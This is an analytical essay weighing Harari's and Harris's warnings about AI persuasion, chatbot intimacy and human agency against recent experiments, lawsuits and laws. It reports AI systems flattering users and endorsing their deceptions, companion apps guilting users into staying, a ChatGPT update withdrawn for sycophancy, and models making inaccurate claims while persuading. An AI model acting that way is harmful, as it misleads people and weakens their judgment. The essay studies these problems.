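Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest test, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They gave some models personal information, such as the participant's starting opinion, their reasons for it, and their age, gender and party. This added only 0.43 points to the average effect. The gain was much larger when a model was told to use facts and evidence, which shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals tailored to people's moral values shifted opinion less than that simple instruction did.

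The contest with the debaters suggests why. An AI model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length. Under those limits, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The claims did not have to be true, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

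Telling a model to give more facts also makes it less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 62 percent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to concentrate on information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people change their minds.

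For a while, the main evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive came from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person, and some of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4 percent of the time. The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, which raised the P value for this second result from 0.04 to 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The estimated benefit was still large, but the study was too small to tell whether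 it was real.

Other results are mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reported in 2024 that ChatGPT could write effective marketing, health and political messages matched to people's psychological traits. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that microtargeted political messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Personal data probably helps a little in some settings.

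So the 2018 idea doesn't apply well to the AI models in these experiments, which persuaded people they knew almost nothing about. The models did learn something during the conversations, since people volunteer their reasons when they argue. That may be part of why conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message in the 2025 experiments. But any competent salesperson listens in this way, and the models differed in having an enormous supply of things to say.

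This also complicates the premise that AI would work by exploiting human weaknesses. People changed their minds largely because they heard many relevant claims, which is often a good reason to do so. Their weakness was that they couldn't tell which claims were false. Petitions were a partial exception. Instructing the AI to supply facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures.

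The same ability can also dispel illusions. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to their specific reasons with evidence against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A short chat thus moved many people whom feeds had supposedly put beyond the reach of evidence. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so whether AI weakens or spreads such beliefs depends greatly on who instructs it.

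### Intimacy

None of these experiments tests what Harari and colleagues say about intimacy. The participants talked to a stranger, usually for less than 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the recipient already knows, so a chatbot that somebody has confided in for a year might be more persuasive than anything researchers have tested.

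People do become attached to chatbots. In a 2025 trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Cathy Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether it was by text or voice, but not how long people spent on it, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

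Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. In more than a third of the goodbyes they examined, the app replied with emotional pressure, such as by making the user feel guilty. In their experiments, such replies could increase the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, often because people were curious or annoyed. This closely resembles Harris's old complaint about engagement, except that a simulated friend holds the user's attention instead of the next video. The study is evidence that intimacy can hold a person's attention, but whether it can also change their politics is a separate question that is harder to test.

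The court cases concern worse harms. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of intense conversations with one of its chatbots. Harris's Center for Humane Technology advised on the case. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's death. OpenAI denies responsibility.

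Garcia's case settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused her son's death. These lawsuits also can't show how common such attachments are. But they make it hard to dismiss the intimacy premise as science fiction, which was a fairly natural reaction in 2023.

### Who is listening?

Harari and colleagues wrote that AI could "gush out a flood" of political speeches, manifestos and holy books. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier replied to such fears in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in October 2023. They argued that misinformation is already plentiful and cheap, that most people see little of it because they get their news elsewhere, and that the minority who consume a lot of it do so because they want it. They concluded that more supply makes little difference unless demand or distribution changes too.

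Evidence from the 2024 elections mostly supported them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of political deepfakes and other AI content from that year. They found that half were not meant to deceive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. The persuasion researchers also agree that the main constraint is reaching people. All three Hackenburg teams paid their participants and doubt that many people would sit through such conversations unpaid.

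The objection is much weaker for chatbots that people already use. Someone who publishes a manifesto has to find readers, but hundreds of millions of people open a chatbot every week and ask it questions, sometimes about politics. The persuasion can also be subtle. The psychologist Jacob Teeny suggested to Science News that somebody might ask a chatbot about dinner and be told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favorite. The companies that build the models are best placed to do this, since they can decide which positions a model will argue for. That is probably a bigger worry than a flood of fake pamphlets.

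### The 2028 forecast

The essay's only prediction with a date was that by 2028 the American presidential race "might no longer be run by humans". Read literally, this means that AI would choose a campaign's strategy, message and spending, with people as figureheads at most. This was far from true of the November 2026 midterms, the last national election before the deadline, in which people stood for office and ran the campaigns.

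The prediction looks more plausible if it means only that AI will do most of the talking. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, a job that used to need large numbers of volunteers. Campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle and have every reason to automate them, so by 2028 a voter who texts back could quite easily be talking to a machine. The literal version will probably turn out to be wrong, because candidates and their managers have very little reason to let AI run the campaign.

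## Human agency and how they propose to protect it

Harari argues that liberal democracy and markets rest on the authority of feelings, the idea that what voters and customers feel is the final ground for decisions. In the 2018 conversation with Thompson, he traced this idea to 18th-century philosophy, which treated a person's choices as something nobody else could reach. He said this was never true, but the mistake did little harm while nobody had the technology to exploit it. Companies and governments are now learning to hack people, by which he means predict and manipulate them, and he thinks a democracy that doesn't adapt will become an "emotional puppet show".

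Fear is his main example. If a foreign government plants a fear in your mind, it feels like your own, and you vote based on it. "My amygdala may be working for Putin," he said, referring to a part of the brain involved in fear.

### Free choices with causes

Harari wants to protect human agency, a person's capacity to form their own aims, make choices based on them and act on those choices. But he says both that free choice was always a myth and that technology is about to take it away, which is contradictory because hacking people can't remove a freedom they never had.

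Compatibilists avoid this problem by holding that a choice can be free even though it has causes, as long as they are the right kind. About 59 percent of philosophers in a 2020 survey accepted or leaned toward this view. In a well-known version from 1971, Harry Frankfurt argued that people act freely when they act on a desire they want to be moved by. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes is less free than one who is content to smoke, though both cravings have causes. Suppose somebody had told the young Harari why he was reaching for a Coke. If he would have shrugged and bought it anyway, the commercial did his agency little harm, but if he would have put it back, the commercial had bypassed his judgment.

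So Harari doesn't need to deny free will, and his warning is stronger if he doesn't. But anyone who could change your desires thoroughly enough could also make you approve of them, and you would still pass Frankfurt's test. Some compatibilists reply that how you came by a desire also matters. This is sensible but hard to apply, since everybody's desires come partly from other people.

Economists had a similar argument long before recommender systems. In 1958 John Kenneth Galbraith wrote that producers use advertising to create the wants they then satisfy, so satisfying those wants proves little about welfare. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that nearly all wants beyond the most basic come from other people. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, he argued, but that doesn't make the wish to read them less worthwhile. Hayek was right that influence alone doesn't discredit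 a choice, but his reply is weaker when the influence would fail if people noticed it.

Other arguments for democracy don't depend on voters' feelings. Karl Popper thought the main point of elections was to let people remove bad rulers without bloodshed. Some philosophers defend equal votes by arguing that nobody has a natural right to rule anyone else. Both arguments hold even if voters' feelings are confused and entirely the product of prior causes. But both require elections that rulers can lose, and a government that could reliably manipulate a majority would never have to leave office. The effects researchers have measured so far are much too small for that.

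Harari has come to rely more on another argument. In the 2023 essay, Harari and colleagues describe democracy as a conversation that breaks down if somebody hacks the language it depends on. Speaking with Raskin in 2024, Harari added that no large democracy existed before newspapers, because millions of people had no way to hold a political conversation. This argument is better than the one about feelings because it depends on whether citizens can talk to and believe one another, which people can at least observe.

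### Harris's answer: trust some ways of deciding more than others

Harris agreed in 2018 that the old picture of rational choice was out of date, but he didn't want people to lose all respect for human choice. He thought some ways of deciding deserve more trust than others, and gave the example of work by James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford. In a deliberative poll, Fishkin's team surveys a random sample of citizens, brings them together for a few days to discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then surveys them again. Harris contrasted this with polling a lonely person who has spent the day looking at photos of friends having fun without them and has then been targeted by Russian advertisers.

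A year later Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 American voters to Texas for a long weekend. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 percent. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government-funded savings bond fell from 62 to 21 percent. These changes are far larger than any produced by experiments on feeds, and they came from people listening to arguments and to each other.

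The organizers also influenced people by choosing the briefing material and the experts, but they did so openly, and supporters of both parties could check the material for bias. This is a workable version of the compatibilist's distinction between good and bad causes. The event's main limitation is scale, because the rest of the electorate does not attend the weekend in Texas. Harris still wanted technology designers to learn from it. He asked at what speed people make thoughtful choices, and suggested that nobody would want a society that makes 100 important choices an hour.

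### A sidekick that works

Harris and Harari mostly discuss technology that works against its user, but technology that works well and in its user's interest is a harder case. In 2018 Harari proposed an "antivirus for the brain", an AI sidekick that would monitor everything its user reads and writes, learn the user's weaknesses and use them only for protection. If you can't stop clicking on funny cat videos, the sidekick would block them and tell you that somebody just tried to hack you. If you dislike Donald Trump, it would guard you against far-fetched stories about him.

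Thompson asked how the sidekick would know that cat videos were a weakness and not something you genuinely liked. Harris said telling the two apart would take a richer philosophy. He imagined replacing the 22-year-old engineer who decides what a teenager sees next with an 80-year-old child psychologist. The psychologist would probably choose better, but the example doesn't explain what makes a choice better.

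In the 2021 podcast, Harris said the sidekick should serve the preferences its user would least regret and exercise the user's capacity to choose. This standard does answer Thompson, because software could learn from what people later regret as well as from what they want in the moment. A user may want three more hours of video tonight and wish tomorrow that they had gone to bed.

Harari replied that the sidekick could change those goals too. If it has advised you for years on what to read and whom to date, it has helped shape what you will later regret. He also worried that its user might remain a child for life. Parents are supposed to stop protecting their children from bad choices at some point, but a perfect sidekick would never have a reason to stop.

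Harris answered that the sidekick should aim at its user's lifelong development. Harari accepted this as a first approximation, which seems about right. Development is a better goal than satisfaction, because an assistant that did all your thinking wouldn't help you develop, however much you liked it. But people disagree about what a well-developed person is like. A devout parent and a secular teacher would build different sidekicks, and a company that chose one answer for a billion users would have extraordinary power over them.

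Part of the problem becomes easier if an AI sidekick is judged by what people can do without it. Raskin proposed a similar rule in the 2024 conversation published by the Center for Humane Technology: the more you use an AI system, the less you should depend on it.

### What chatbots do to judgment now

Chatbots are the closest thing to a sidekick people have, and they tend to flatter. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted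 the model more.

People are less likely to regret what they did if a chatbot has convinced them they were right, so a sidekick could score well on Harris's standard of regret by flattering its user.

For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They found a severe risk in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, most often when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Some users sent partners or relatives messages written entirely by Claude, then came back to say they wished they had trusted their own instincts. But users who had acted on false beliefs kept rating their conversations highly. These findings suggest that regret helps when users experience the consequences of their actions, but not when the AI has changed the beliefs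 they would use to judge them.

Even a rate below one in a thousand would mean a great many conversations, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Users also tended to rate the riskier conversations higher, so a company that trains on approval could unintentionally make the problem worse. OpenAI did something like this in April 2025, when it released a version of ChatGPT that was so flattering the company withdrew it within days. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

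People also hand over judgment on questions that have right answers. In experiments with 1,372 people, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) offered an AI assistant for reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether it was correct. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. Using the assistant made people more confident even after errors. These were trick puzzles with little at stake, and people may be more careful about their own lives.

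The best evidence for Harari's worry about lifelong children comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterward, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4 percent. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so something else may explain the drop. Still, these were trained adults using a tool that works, and they seem to have become worse at the job without it.

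### What they have asked for

Harari's first advice in 2018 was the ancient maxim "know yourself." He said people in Socrates' time could put this off because nobody was competing to know them better, but now companies and governments are, so people should get to know themselves a little faster. He meditates for two hours a day, and suggested therapy, art or sports for people who prefer them.

Harris thought self-awareness was necessary but not enough. Somebody in a virtual reality headset knows there is no cliff but still doesn't want to be pushed off it, and flattery feels good even when the flatterer admits to making it up. B. J. Fogg, who founded the Stanford lab where Harris studied, had found evidence for Harris's point about flattery in a 1997 study with Clifford Nass. Students who knew that a computer's praise had nothing to do with their work felt about as good as students who thought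 it was sincere.

Both men also told people to act together. Harari said fifty people in an organization can do far more than fifty separate activists. Harris pointed out that a teenager who quits Instagram still lives among friends who use it, and that setting your phone to grayscale doesn't change what your neighbors believe.

Harris's main legal proposal was a fiduciary duty, the kind of duty that bars a lawyer from using your secrets against you. He argued that a technology company that knows more about you than you do should owe you the same duty. Harari objected that you choose to hire a lawyer, whereas a camera can watch you in the street without your knowing. The objection is sound, so the duty suits a sidekick you choose to use much better than it suits surveillance. In 2019 the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen also objected that a company's directors already owe duties to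 shareholders, who profit when users stay on the screen.

The 2021 podcast added a proposal to ban microtargeted advertising. A ban would hurt the business model Harris blames, but would probably do little about persuasion by chatbots, which hardly need personal data to change minds.

By 2023, Harari and colleagues were asking that AI spread no faster than cultures can safely absorb it. They compared AI companies to drug companies, which can't sell a medicine before testing it. Harari himself weakened the comparison in 2024, when he said that a company can test whether a product is safe in a narrow sense, but that nobody can test history in a laboratory. Slowing the spread of AI therefore helps only if somebody is watching what it does to society and can act on what they see.

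The essay considers the objection that the West might lose to China if it slows down, and replies that releasing uncontrolled AI into society could itself make the West lose. This is a fair argument against putting half-tested chatbots into every school and office. It is a much weaker argument for slowing research, because a government could hold back consumer products while its military went ahead, and a rival could do the same.

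Harari's requests to lawmakers in 2024 were more specific:

- **A ban on counterfeit humans.** AI may talk to people, but it has to disclose that it is AI. Harari compared this to laws against counterfeit money, which protect trust in the real kind.
- **Liability for algorithms.** A platform should answer for what its software chooses to promote, though not for everything its users post.
- **An international institution to study AI.** It would have government money and skilled staff, and would tell all countries what is happening. "Before teeth, we need eyes," as he put it.

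Raskin also proposed a ban on business models that "commodify human intimacy" and said that about a quarter of what companies spend on making AI more powerful should go to steering it.

Disclosure would protect trust, but it may not do much to reduce AI's power to persuade. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans policy messages written by AI and found that labeling them as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

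### Business models or global rules

Harris has always looked first at how companies make money and how that shapes what they build. In 2018 he wanted Apple and Google, which control the phone, to protect users from attention-seeking apps, and he thought Facebook could replace advertising with small payments. He still took this approach in March 2026, when he joked on Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification that his work was finished. In the future he imagined, a lawsuit like those against the tobacco companies had forced platforms to reward "unlikely consensus" instead of outrage, and dating apps had to pay for events where people could meet.

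Harari agreed that advertising mattered but doubted that fixing it would be enough. He said that some of the smartest people in the world had spent years working out how to make others click on ads, and that political operators had since adopted their methods. Even if Google and Facebook abandoned these methods, others would keep using them. He thought only global cooperation could work.

Harris agreed at once, so the disagreement is mostly about where to start. He compared the task to Britain's abolition of slavery, which he said had cost 2 percent of national income a year for 60 years. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape put it at about 1.8 percent. Britain feared that France would profit from its sacrifice, so it made abolition an international cause.

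The flattery problem supports Harari here. In April 2025, OpenAI sold subscriptions and showed no ads, yet it trained its model to please people in ways that were bad for them. Changing how a company makes money doesn't help if it still measures success by user approval. Harris's interest in design is still useful, because OpenAI could fix a bad update in days, which is faster than global cooperation has ever worked.

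### What they have signed

Both men signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The letter asked laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories continued their work, and governments did not intervene.

Both also signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely. The institute released the statement on 22 October 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that supporters ranged from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon. In *Prominent Scientists,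 Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes Harari's view that superintelligence would probably break "the very operating system of human civilization" and was unnecessary because controllable tools could provide the benefits.

Harris explained his signature in a post quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He wrote that neither America nor China would win by building something it couldn't control, and that the two countries had already agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. He overstated the second point. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which still allows AI elsewhere in those systems.

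The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that a prohibition would fail without global coordination, and that this coordination would require a global body with dangerous power. Harari had raised part of this problem himself in 2024, when he called a treaty against autonomous weapons almost impossible to enforce because a country could develop them in a secret laboratory. He said a treaty to fund an institution would be easier to verify. He didn't explain why a ban on superintelligence would be different. The best answer is probably that training the largest models takes enormous data centers, which are hard to hide.

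The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is closer to Harris's concerns. Harris and the Center for Humane Technology endorsed it, as did Megan Garcia, who had sued Character.AI over her son's death. Harari was not among the listed endorsers by April 2026, though that doesn't show he disagrees with it. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) tested support for the declaration's principles among 1,004 likely American voters. Of these, 73 percent wanted to protect children and families from AI designed to create emotional dependence, and 69 percent would prohibit superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. Overall, respondents preferred human control to fast development by 80 percent to 10, but this result is less impressive because the human control option also promised strong privacy and protected children, while the fast development option offered few rules.

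### What has become law

The rule against fake humans has made the most progress. Since 2019 California has banned passing off bots as human to sell something or influence a vote. Governor Gavin Newsom signed further AI safety legislation in autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported. One law from that autumn requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbots are AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. The European Union's AI Act has a broader disclosure rule, which took effect in August 2026.

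The AI Act also contains the nearest thing to a law against hacking people. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behavior in ways that cause significant harm. Regulators will find the ban hard to enforce because they have to show both the distortion and the harm.

The EU has adopted part of the ban on microtargeting. Its Digital Services Act bans platforms from targeting ads at children by profiling them, or at anyone by using sensitive data such as religion or sexual orientation. Under this law, Coca-Cola could not use a platform's guess about the young Harari's sexuality to target ads at him. Stricter rules on political ads followed in October 2025, and Meta and Google stopped carrying political ads in the EU.

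In America, Harari's idea of liability has done better in court than in Congress. In August 2024 a federal appeals court let a mother sue TikTok over videos that its algorithm had recommended to her 10-year-old daughter, who died attempting a "blackout challenge". The court reasoned, much as Harari does, that the recommendations were TikTok's own conduct. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024, but the House did not, and the bill died when that Congress ended. Raskin mistakenly told the 2024 audience that Congress had just passed it.

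The United Nations created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel resembles the "eyes" Harari asked for, but it can't force companies to share information and has far less money than he had in mind. No country has prohibited superintelligence. Congress has not adopted the fiduciary duty Harris proposed in 2018, although Senator Brian Schatz introduced a bill in December of that year that would have required online companies to act loyally toward the people whose data they hold.
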